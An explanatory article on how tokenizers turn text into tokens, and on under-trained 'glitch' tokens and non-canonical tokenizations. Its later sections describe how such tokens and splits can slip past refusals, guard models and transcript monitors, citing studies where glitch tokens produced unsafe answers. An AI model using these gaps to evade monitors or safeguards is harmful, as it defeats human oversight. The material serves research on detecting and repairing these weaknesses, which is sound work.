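# Tokenizers and text normalization as a source of alignment and oversight failures

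## How text becomes tokens and turns back into text

A tokenizer is a program that converts text into numbers for a language model to process, and converts the model's output back into text. Models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen take in a sequence of these numbers, called token IDs, and produce new ones one at a time. Each ID identifies one entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, so the models have no direct access to letters or words.

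Most of the work of making these models safe is done on text rather than tokens. Developers write example conversations to teach a model which requests to refuse, filters and classifiers check text for harmful content, and people looking for misbehaviour read transcripts. These methods rely on the text accurately representing what the model processes, which it usually does. But the conversion between text and tokens has several steps, and some of them discard information, turn different inputs into the same output, or give a different result when a second program repeats them.

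### From characters to word-like pieces

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is small by current standards, but its tokenizer belongs to the same family as those of most later models. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the opening of a proverb: `"In the kingdom of the blind, the`. The string has 33 characters, including the opening quotation mark and six spaces.

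A computer stores each character as a number. Unicode, the international standard for writing systems, assigns these numbers, which are called code points. Written in base 16, capital I is U+0049, n is U+006E and the space is U+0020. Unicode now covers more than 150,000 characters in 168 scripts and has room for over a million (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A few code points stand for invisible formatting marks.

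Files and networks carry bytes, so software has to write the code points as bytes, nearly always in UTF-8. Basic English letters, digits and punctuation take one byte each, so the proverb is 33 bytes long. Other characters take two to four bytes. Most Chinese characters need three, and emojis need four. The Spanish ñ needs two. Its code point is U+00F1, or 11110001 in binary. UTF-8 pads this to eleven bits, splits them into groups of five and six (00011 and 110001), and adds the fixed prefix 110 to the first group and 10 to the second, which gives the bytes C3 B1.

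Before splitting text, a tokenizer may normalize it by rewriting equivalent sequences of code points as one standard sequence. Some tokenizers also remove details such as capitalization and accents. Hugging Face's lesson *Normalization and pre-tokenization* gives an example in which the tokenizer of one version of Google's BERT model turns "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". No later step can recover the capital or the accents. GPT-2's tokenizer does not normalize text.

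The next step is pre-tokenization, which roughly splits the text into word-like pieces. GPT-2's rule splits at spaces and punctuation but keeps each space attached to the word after it, so the proverb becomes nine pieces: the quotation mark, "In", " the", " kingdom", " of", " the", " blind", the comma and " the". Keeping the spaces makes the original text recoverable. BERT's tokenizer discards repeated spaces, as Hugging Face notes, so its output does not always decode to the original text.

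### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

The tokenizer then has to turn these pieces into vocabulary entries. Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language because translation systems had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and failed on any word outside them. With BPE, a system whose training data lacked the word "lower" can still represent it as "low" and "er".

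BPE training happens once and produces a list of merges, which encoding then applies to new text. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a toy corpus that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u. Training counts every adjacent pair, merges the most frequent pair into a new entry, and counts again. The pair u+g, for instance, occurs in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", so its count is 10 + 5 + 5 = 20.

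| Round | Counts of neighbouring pairs | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u+g 20, p+u 17, u+n 16, h+u 15, g+s 5, b+u 4 | ug |
| 2 | u+n 16, h+ug 15, p+u 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+u 4 | un |
| 3 | h+ug 15, p+un 12, p+ug 5, ug+s 5, b+un 4 | hug |
| 4 | p+un 12, p+ug 5, hug+s 5, b+un 4 | pun |

To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, regardless of how often each pair occurs in the new text. The word "bug" starts as b, u, g. The first merge joins u and g, and no other merge applies, so the result is b + ug. The word "unhug" starts as u, n, h, u, g. The first merge gives u, n, h, ug, the second gives un, h, ug, and the third gives un + hug.

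This toy tokenizer has no entry for the letter m, so it replaces the m in "mug" with an "unknown" entry. GPT-2 and most later models avoid this problem by starting from bytes instead of letters. Text in any script is made up of the same 256 possible bytes, so nothing is unknown. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries: the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special entry that marks the end of a text. Newer vocabularies have as many as 200,000 entries.

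Because merges follow frequency rather than meaning, they can split words in odd places. GPT-2 encodes "Thing" as "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Jurafsky and Martin found that "anyhow" after a space is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two. They also found that a 16-word Spanish recipe sentence took 33 tokens, while its English translation took 18 and left all 14 of its words whole, because the text used to build such vocabularies is mostly English. If that text differs from the model's training data, some tokens rarely appear in training and the model learns little about them.

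Two other common methods are WordPiece and Unigram. WordPiece, which BERT uses, also merges pairs, but it scores a pair by how often its parts occur together relative to how often each occurs overall. To encode a word, it repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the remaining text. Unigram training instead starts with a large vocabulary and drops the entries whose removal does the least harm. The encoder then picks the most probable split. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that Unigram, unlike the other two, allows several valid splits of one word, which often suits languages with rich word endings better but takes more computation.

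### From token IDs to an answer on the screen

All nine pieces of the proverb are single entries in GPT-2's vocabulary. After the quotation mark, their IDs are 818, 262, 13239, 286, 262, 7770, 11 and 262. The number 262, which appears three times, stands for " the" but contains no information about the letters t, h and e. A model can learn how its tokens are spelled only indirectly, during training.

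The model's first operation is a table lookup. Each ID selects one row of a large matrix, and that row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) that training has adjusted. The layers of the network then combine the embeddings with one another. At the end, the output layer computes a score z for every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

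p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all entries j.

For the proverb, GPT-2 assigned a probability of 0.98 to " one", ID 530. The software around the model then chooses an ID, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Vieira and colleagues always took the most probable token and obtained 530, 12, 18834, 582, 318, 5822 and 526. Decoding replaces each ID with its bytes, joins the bytes and interprets them as UTF-8, which here gives ` one-eyed man is king."` The last ID covers both the full stop and the closing quotation mark.

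Decoding is only reliable on the whole token sequence. A token may end in the middle of a character that takes several bytes, and decoding that token alone can lose data, according to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's tokenizer library. After decoding, the device uses fonts and layout to draw the text that a person sees. The font, rather than the code point, determines a character's shape, so two different code points can look identical when drawn.

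In the second half of the same experiment, Vieira and colleagues added one space to the end of the prompt, a change that is nearly invisible on a screen. The tokenizer turned that space into a separate token, 220, so the proverb could continue only with "one" without a leading space, which is a different token with ID 505. Its probability was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the model wrote "ills of the world are seen" instead. In the training data, the space before "one" is almost always part of the token " one", so GPT-2 had practically never seen a lone space token followed by "one". Stronger models may recover better, but every tokenizer that attaches spaces to words creates this kind of boundary.

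### One text, many token sequences

A deterministic tokenizer produces exactly one token sequence for a given string, the canonical tokenization. Any other sequence that decodes to the same string is a non-canonical tokenization. Such sequences exist because BPE keeps the small pieces in the vocabulary after merging them. For example, "The", "T" and "he" are all tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open model family, so "T" followed by "he" decodes to the same text as "The". *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) uses this as its basic example. A word of n letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, depending on which pieces the vocabulary contains, so the number of tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

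*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes tokenization with two functions, an encoder τ from strings to token sequences and a decoder κ from token sequences to strings. Encoding any string s and decoding the result returns the same string, so κ(τ(s)) = s. Decoding a token sequence d and encoding the resulting text, τ(κ(d)), is called re-encoding. It returns d only if d is canonical, which makes it a simple test of whether a sequence is canonical. For example, GPT-2's IDs 83 and 258 are "t" and "he", which decode to "the", but "the" encodes to the single ID 1169, so the sequence 83, 258 is not canonical. Re-encoding happens whenever a system stores a conversation as text and later feeds that text to a model.

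A model can produce non-canonical token sequences without being tampered with. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so even a model trained only on canonical sequences assigns some probability to every other sequence. The probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that decode to it. Experiments in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) indicate that the canonical tokenization is the most likely one and that its probability is very close to the whole sum.

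Dong and Qin measured how often ordinarily sampled answers change token IDs when they are decoded and encoded again. They drew 2,048 answers in each of twelve settings, using four models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on addition and on school mathematics with and without a chat format. For the smallest model on school mathematics, 4.1% and 5.2% of the answers came back with different IDs. In the other ten settings the share was at most 0.39%, and no more than 0.08% of the tokens differed in any setting. In most mismatches, the model had produced two or more pieces where the encoder would have used a longer one. Non-canonical output is therefore rare when a model answers questions, but these rates are weak evidence about situations where a model is rewarded for unusual tokens or a person picks the tokens.

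*Say Anything but This* (2026) examines models that have to replace words in a text. A model could replace the single token "unbelievable" (ID 66917) with the three tokens "un", "bel" and "ievable" (IDs 602, 8145 and 179086), which decode to the same word. The two versions have different embeddings in the network, but anyone who has only the decoded text can't tell them apart.

### Tokens that mark structure

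Some vocabulary entries, called special tokens, mark structure instead of standing for text. *Key Concepts*, the documentation of the Qwen models, reports 151,646 vocabulary entries, of which BPE produced 151,643. The other three are special tokens that mark the end of a document, the start of a turn in a conversation and the end of a turn.

A chat model receives a whole conversation as a single token sequence, divided by special tokens. A fixed pattern called the chat template formats each message as an opening marker, the name of the role (system for the developer's instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model), the message itself and a closing marker. Chat windows normally hide the markers and role names. The markers also have a written form made of ordinary characters, and when a user's message contains that form, the software must either convert it to the special token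 or leave it as plain text.

### Where refusals, guard models and monitors come in

Training on large amounts of text, or pretraining, produces a model that continues documents but does not yet reliably answer questions and has no particular tendency to refuse harmful ones. Developers add both behaviours in post-training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests paired with good responses and adjust the model so that the tokens of each response become more probable after the tokens of its request. For some requests, such as one for help with a crime, the good response is a refusal. A later stage usually uses comparisons. People or other models judge which of two responses is better, and training shifts probability towards the preferred one, either directly from the pairs, as in direct preference optimization, or through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates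 responses and receives scores for them. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, examined two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, at four points in this process: the base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization, and the final version.

A refusal produced by this process is a learned tendency, stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities, and no separate rule checks what a request means. The tendency responds to token sequences. Because the requests in the training data pass through the tokenizer, the model learns to refuse almost entirely from canonical tokenizations.

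In addition to refusals, developers use checks at different points on the path from input text to output text. A guard model is a separate classifier, often a smaller language model, that labels content as acceptable or harmful. It typically checks the user's message before the main model answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both. A monitor is a person or program that reads the transcript of what a model did, including its written reasoning, and looks for signs of misbehaviour such as deception or sabotage. Simpler filters that search for particular words often run alongside guard models and monitors.

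| Reader | What it usually receives | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Token IDs, including special tokens | Lookup of embeddings |
| Word filter | A string of code points | Comparison with a list of words or patterns |
| Guard model | The string of a message or an answer | Tokenization with the guard's own tokenizer |
| Automated monitor | The stored text of a transcript | Tokenization with the monitor's own tokenizer |
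| Human reviewer | Rendered text | Reading |

Only the main model receives the token IDs on which its refusals depend. A guard model with a different vocabulary splits the same message into different tokens, and it may normalize the text first even if the main model does not. An automated monitor that shares the main model's tokenizer still re-encodes the text, so "T" followed by "he" becomes the single token "The". A human reviewer is furthest removed from the token IDs, seeing only decoded text as the fonts render it, without anything the chat window hides. For an ordinary English message, they all get much the same content, which is why oversight through text works as well as it does.

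## Vocabulary entries that a model barely learned

The embedding matrix has a row for every vocabulary entry, including entries that hardly ever occurred in the model's training data. If such a token appears in the input, the network receives a vector that holds little or no information about the text the token stands for. Researchers call these entries under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens when they cause odd behaviour.

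### How a token misses its training

Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a sample of text, and then train the model on a much larger collection with different contents. A string that is frequent in the sample can get its own token. If the larger collection lacks the pages that contained the string, the token stays in the vocabulary but rarely or never appears during training.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that, in models with separate input and output matrices, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the input. Otherwise, only weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, can change the embedding. The input embeddings of these tokens therefore stay at their small random starting values or drift towards zero.

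The output layer works differently, because the softmax includes every entry at every training step. The score of entry i is z(i) = w(i) · h, where w(i) is the entry's output row and h is the network's final vector. When i is not the correct next token, the gradient of the loss for that row is p(i)h, where p(i) is the probability the model assigns to i, and training subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the row. A token that is never correct receives only these subtractions. The output rows of all unused tokens therefore move in a similar direction, away from the average h, and the network learns to give them very low scores.

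### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across such tokens while studying how GPT models arrange their embeddings. They clustered the embeddings and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. They kept finding the same few strings, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", where they had expected words related to the rest of the cluster. Many of these strings were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

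When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older GPT-3 model gave more varied answers, which included saying it could not hear the user, repeating a different word, spelling out unrelated letters and insulting the user. Some prompts produced different answers on different runs even though the software was set to pick the most probable token every time. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations were almost equally probable, so rounding errors determined which one was picked.

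They then wrote prompts asking for each of the 50,257 tokens to be repeated. After a second round with ChatGPT, there were 374 tokens left that the models could not repeat properly. About 241 of these were pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The other 133 or so caused the stranger behaviour. This difference matters for later counts because a model may have learned a word piece well and still tend not to output it alone.

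Many of the odd strings looked like text from online shops, game logs and Reddit. A follow-up post by Rumbelow and Watkins, *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology*, traced several to the product pages of an online shop and identified SolidGoldMagikarp as a Reddit user. They suggested that the tokenizer's data had included such pages while the model's more heavily curated training data had not. ChatGPT appeared to have been fixed by 14 February 2023, but older GPT-3 models still behaved strangely.

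### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Asking a model to repeat every token is slow, and the answers mix several kinds of failure. Land and Bartolo developed a method that first checks the tokenizer and weights, then uses prompts only to confirm the findings.

Land and Bartolo begin by re-encoding each vocabulary entry. An entry that does not return its own ID is unreachable, meaning that no ordinary text produces it. Other entries cannot be decoded because they contain only some of a character's bytes. They set both groups aside because a program can't easily build test prompts for them.

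The second step ranks the remaining tokens with an indicator computed from the weights. If the model has separate input and output matrices, the indicator is the length, or norm, of the input embedding:

N(i) = ‖E_in(i)‖

A low value suggests that training hardly touched the row. Some models use one matrix for both purposes, and then the updates to the output layer change the input embeddings too. For these, Land and Bartolo start from a set T of entries that are known to be unused, such as placeholders or spare rows at the end of the matrix, and average their output rows:

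u = (1/|T|) Σ E_out(i), where the sum runs over the entries in T.

They then compute the cosine distance between every output row and this average:

C(i) = 1 − (E_out(i) · u) / (‖E_out(i)‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero means that the row points in the same direction as the unused ones.

Finally, they take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test each one with repetitive prompts that would make the model almost certain to produce it if it were a normal token. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

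Land and Bartolo checked the indicators against training-data token counts for OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers provided them. The indicators tracked how often tokens occurred across ten orders of magnitude. Prompting the model with 49,575 tokens confirmed 191 as barely learned, and prompting it with only the top 2% (993 tokens) found 175 of those. The 2% limit therefore misses few tokens in a model like OLMo, but it can be too low for others. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested candidates were confirmed, so more probably fell below the cutoff.

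| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
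| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The GPT-2 family provides good evidence that tokens end up under-trained when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different data. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but had different training data, and it has three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of them is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is not among GPT-2's confirmed tokens. GPT-NeoX has a vocabulary of similar size, but its developers built the tokenizer from the model's training data, and it has only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has well over a hundred.

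### What kinds of tokens are affected

Many under-trained tokens are intermediate pieces left over from byte-pair encoding. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer formed " TheNitrome" while building " TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer uses the shorter one only when "Fan" doesn't follow, which is rare.

*MinGram* (2026) shows that newly built vocabularies still have this problem. It reports how often tokens from vocabularies built on one text collection occurred in another, ClimbMix. In the byte-pair tokenizer, 172 tokens occurred at most 718 times, including " Entreprene", " lawsu" and " practition". The token " practition" was already on Rumbelow and Watkins's list in 2023. A Unigram tokenizer had 24 such rare tokens, and the MinGram design had 9. Unigram avoids most merge fragments, although a few of its entries never occurred.

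Other under-trained tokens come from text that repeats a string many times in one place. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the code model StarCoder2 to one document that repeated a nonsense variable name to show how long names in Java can be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model. In CodeGemma and Qwen2.5 Coder, which have larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

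Software errors also create vocabulary entries that a model barely learns. The developers of Cohere's Command R models added over 1,400 emoji tokens by hand, but Land and Bartolo found that no text could produce them. A conversion error in a program for reading Wikipedia pages also created tokens that combine a flag with invisible characters.

Tokens for partial UTF-8 sequences are harder to assess because researchers can't type them into a prompt. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the 256 single-byte tokens in four recent models, including Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* Thirteen byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, and in all four models exactly those thirteen embeddings were still at their starting values. In Qwen3.8-27B, the unused embeddings had a median norm of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens.

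The other bytes were well trained. Zhang and colleagues estimated how often they occurred in training by tokenizing 540 MB of public text in 33 languages and weighting the results by plausible mixtures of training data. Assuming 36 trillion training tokens, the number published for the earlier Qwen3, a typical byte from outside the basic English range would have occurred about 700 million times. These bytes make up 0.003% of Qwen3.8's tokens for Russian text and 45% for Amharic. A token that holds part of a character is therefore not necessarily under-trained. The risk is greater for longer fragments, which merging leaves behind just as it leaves " practition".

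Norms are also less reliable than the OLMo results suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that the norm rises with frequency only up to a point, which differs from model to model, so they treat it as a rough estimate of frequency. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found that Chinese gambling advertisements and Abkhaz words had unusually high norms in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. A reader objected that many factors affect a norm and that the article's conclusions needed controlled experiments.

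Finke's article also has an example from a deployed model, GPT-5. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which extends the one that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share. Finke could therefore look for suspicious tokens in the open *gpt-oss* weights and try them on GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The two words have related meanings, so the model had learned something about the token but not how to write it.

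### Behavioural tests and their much higher counts

A second line of research defines glitch tokens by what models fail to do with them, regardless of how often they occurred in training. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested seven models that used three tokenizers with 182,517 tokens in total. They asked the models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks on it, and found 7,895 (4.3%). They sorted the tokens and the resulting behaviour into five types each. Spelling mistakes and random characters were the most common behaviour.

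Li and colleagues also noticed that glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space. Their detector, GlitchHunter, builds a graph of neighbouring embeddings, tests groups of them and repeatedly narrows the search. It needed 73% fewer queries than testing every token, but on average it found only 63% of the glitch tokens.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at USENIX Security in August, is the most ambitious project so far and covers the assessment, detection and repair of glitch tokens. Its detection framework, GlitchQuiz, draws on how people learn a language. It uses the same three tasks as Li and colleagues but varies the wording of the prompts, so that a single awkward phrase has less influence on the result. GlitchQuiz found more glitch tokens than earlier methods. The repair method, GlitchEdit, changes embeddings without further training.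 The researchers informed nine model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, of their findings.

Two months later, several of the same researchers ran the three GlitchQuiz tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten models (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *GlitchPatch*). They turned off the Qwen models' written reasoning.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed any task | Failed to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
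| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 (11.9%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 36,045 (13.8%) | 21,740 (8.3%) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 20,444 (13.2%) | 12,204 (7.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 15,878 (12.4%) | 10,049 (7.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 22,026 (17.2%) | 11,733 (9.1%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 6,240 (19.5%) | 3,058 (9.6%) |

These shares are more than ten times the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo typically found, even where the tokenizer is the same. The gap reflects a looser test rather than much worse vocabularies. Here one inexact answer is enough to count a token, whereas Land and Bartolo count it only if several prompts designed to produce it all fail. One of the failures in Qwen3.8 is "rastructure", a piece of "infrastructure" similar to the "ignty" of 2023. The larger Llama model also fails on about 6,000 fewer tokens than the smaller one with the same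 vocabulary, so part of the count reflects general skill at spelling and counting. The lower figures are better estimates of how many tokens are severely under-trained, and the higher ones of how many can cause a mistake somewhere.

Such mistakes also occur in realistic tasks. "Fortawesome", the name of an icon library for websites, is a single glitch token in one of the tested models. That model described a fort-building game when asked about it, but answered correctly when the user put a space after "fort". Tang and colleagues took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and put them in copying tasks, unfinished code and questions about named things. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

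### Vectors added after training

A developer can also create untested vectors by replacing the tokenizer of a trained model, for example to encode a poorly covered language in fewer tokens. Each new vocabulary entry needs a vector, which developers usually derive from existing ones because random values damage performance.

*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) presents a widely used way to do this with a second model, the donor, which already has the new token. The method takes tokens that both models share and finds a small set whose donor vectors d(j), with weights β(j), add up to roughly the donor's vector for the new token. It then applies the same weights to the receiving model's vectors b(j):

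x_donor ≈ Σ β(j) d(j), and x_new = Σ β(j) b(j)

The result is a reasonable guess if the shared tokens relate to one another the same way in both models, but no training step has tested this assumption. It clearly fails for numbers when one tokenizer splits them into single digits and the other into groups of digits, which harms mathematical reasoning.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports scores for Qwen3 models before and after such a transplant for Portuguese, with no further training. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 55.5 to 50.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but from 50.8 to 26.1 on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Multiple-choice tests alone would have missed most of the damage, because they hardly depend on whether the model can produce the new tokens.

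Further training can repair a new token's vector only if the token occurs in the training text. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added Estonian tokens to a Llama 3 model, initialized each new vector as an average of old ones, and trained the model on Estonian and English. More of the added tokens went unused when they came from a separately built tokenizer than when they came from continuing the original tokenizer's merges.

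Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* that a vector can be harmless in the donor model but disruptive in the receiving model, and that ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove the problem. They describe workflows that isolate or test new rows before a model goes into use.

### Consequences for refusals and monitors

Failures to repeat, spell or explain particular strings are well established. The vulnerability scanner garak includes a routine test for them that aims to make the model fail to repeat a word. The effect on safety training was more speculative in 2024, when Land and Bartolo mentioned that these strings might get around a model's safeguards but did not measure this.

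Tang and colleagues reported in their August study that glitch tokens can produce unsafe answers across model families and can affect moderation systems, and that the GlitchEdit repair reduced the average unsafe rate from 96.36% to 2.87%. In their October tests of harmful requests, the rate started much lower, at 23.4%, and fell to 6.1% after repair, so the size of the risk evidently depends on the test. The October repair changed only the token IDs and left the text of the requests unchanged, so the tokens themselves, and not just the strange wording, probably contributed to the failures.

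The effect on monitors that read long transcripts is still conjecture. A monitor built on the same model has the same embedding matrix, so a file name or user name that the first model misread would give the monitor the same uninformative vector. The monitor could then miss what the name refers to or produce an erratic verdict. A monitor from another model family would usually split the string differently and might read it without trouble, though the results on moderation systems suggest that a different vocabulary doesn't protect completely. A human reviewer can read and copy "SolidGoldMagikarp" more reliably than the model could in 2023.

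### Repairing the vocabulary

The most obvious repair is to remove the entry, but this is risky with byte-pair encoding because the tokenizer may need a bad token to build a good one. Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produced the glitch tokens of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B. This fixed 37% and 41% of them, respectively, but broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens. For example, without "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure", so it split the word into three pieces, which the model handled badly. Because normal tokens far outnumber glitch tokens, both models ended up with more failures than before.

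Other methods change the model instead of the vocabulary. GlitchEdit mixes a token's vector with those of up to ten normal neighbours. In the October comparison, it tried different proportions and accepted a change only if the token then passed behavioural tests. *GlitchProber* (2024) leaves the vectors unchanged and corrects the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from them. *GlitchCleaner* (2026) trains only small added branches, which become active only for glitch tokens and increase the number of parameters by less than 0.1%.

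The GlitchPatch method works outside the model. It blocks the ID of a known glitch token and substitutes a non-canonical tokenization of the same string. To choose among the possible splits, it tests the most promising ones with twelve prompts and computes a score:

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02A/8

F is the number of prompts that originally failed but now succeed, R the number that originally succeeded but now fail, P the number that originally succeeded, and A the number of additional tokens. The best split must score above 0.05 and pass further tests before it enters a table of substitutions.

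| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting merge rules (two models) | Tokenizer | 37–41% | 6.5–9.7% |
| Correcting activations | Running model | 24.6% | 0.024% |
| Mixing vectors | Embedding matrix | 58.4% | 0.012% |
| Training added branches | Model, with new parameters | 70.7% | 0.046% |
| Substituting IDs | Input sequence | 85.1% | 0% |

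The last four rows are averages over ten models. The zero follows from the design, since an input without a listed token reaches the model unchanged. GlitchPatch's developers ran the whole comparison, and the other methods might do better under different conditions. *GlitchCleaner*, for instance, reports an average repair rate of 86.88% in its own tests. The 85.1% comes from the same three kinds of task that guided the choice of splits. In the more realistic tests with questions, copying and code, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so many errors remained.

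Substitution is nevertheless the easiest repair to add to a model already in use, and the easiest to reverse. It can't fix about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8. These are mostly single bytes and other short pieces that can't be spelled with other tokens. The substitution table must also be rebuilt whenever the weights or the tokenizer change, which took 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight A100 processors.

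Developers who are still building a tokenizer can avoid much of this work. Land and Bartolo recommend choosing tokenizer data that represents the model's training data and processing both the same way. They also recommend encoding and decoding the whole vocabulary to find unreachable entries, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. *From Where Words Come* adds that limiting the influence of large code repositories would keep many useless variable names out of the vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025), a tokenizer design for several languages, uses the last tenth of its vocabulary for common sequences of several words. In models with one billion parameters, this left far fewer under-trained tokens than filling that tenth with more word pieces.

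## How well models read unusual tokenizations

The GlitchPatch repair works because a model can often read a string from pieces that its tokenizer would never produce. Since 2025, researchers have tested this ability on whole prompts by changing the token IDs but not the characters.

### Counting the tokenizations of a string

Zheng and colleagues count the possible splits with a recurrence. Number the positions in a string of n characters from 0 to n, and let W(i) be the number of ways to tokenize the part after position i:

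W(n) = 1, and W(i) = Σ W(j), where the sum runs over every j > i such that the characters from i to j form a vocabulary entry.

Each term stands for one choice of the next token and counts the ways to tokenize what remains after it. For the string "cat" and a vocabulary of c, a, t, ca, at and cat, the calculation starts at the end:

| Position | Remaining text | Possible next tokens | Number of tokenizations |
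|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | none | W(3) = 1 |
| 2 | t | t | W(2) = W(3) = 1 |
| 1 | at | a, at | W(1) = W(2) + W(3) = 2 |
| 0 | cat | c, ca, cat | W(0) = W(1) + W(2) + W(3) = 4 |

The four tokenizations are cat, ca + t, c + at and c + a + t.

Each word can be split independently, so the counts multiply. Three words with four splits each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tokenizations, and 100 words with only two splits each have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations of its own abstract with Llama 2's vocabulary. Counting them is fast because the recurrence handles each position only once. Adding up the probabilities that a model assigns to them is much harder. The same paper proves that no efficient method exists under standard assumptions, so experiments rely on samples.

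The usual sampling method gives every possible tokenization of a text the same probability. This tends to produce short pieces, because most possible tokenizations split the text finely. If every substring were a token, a uniform sample would split the text at half of the boundaries between letters on average, and the average piece would be about two letters long.

### Scores on twenty benchmarks

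Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models eleven multiple-choice benchmarks and nine that require a written answer. They ran each benchmark with canonical tokens, with random finer splits of those tokens, and with one token per character. None of the models received extra training. The table shows the average share of its canonical score that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
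|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The higher a model scored on ordinary input, the more robust it was to unusual tokenizations. All three models kept slightly more of their score on written answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models write in canonical tokens even after an unusual prompt, so after a few words they have normally tokenized text to build on.

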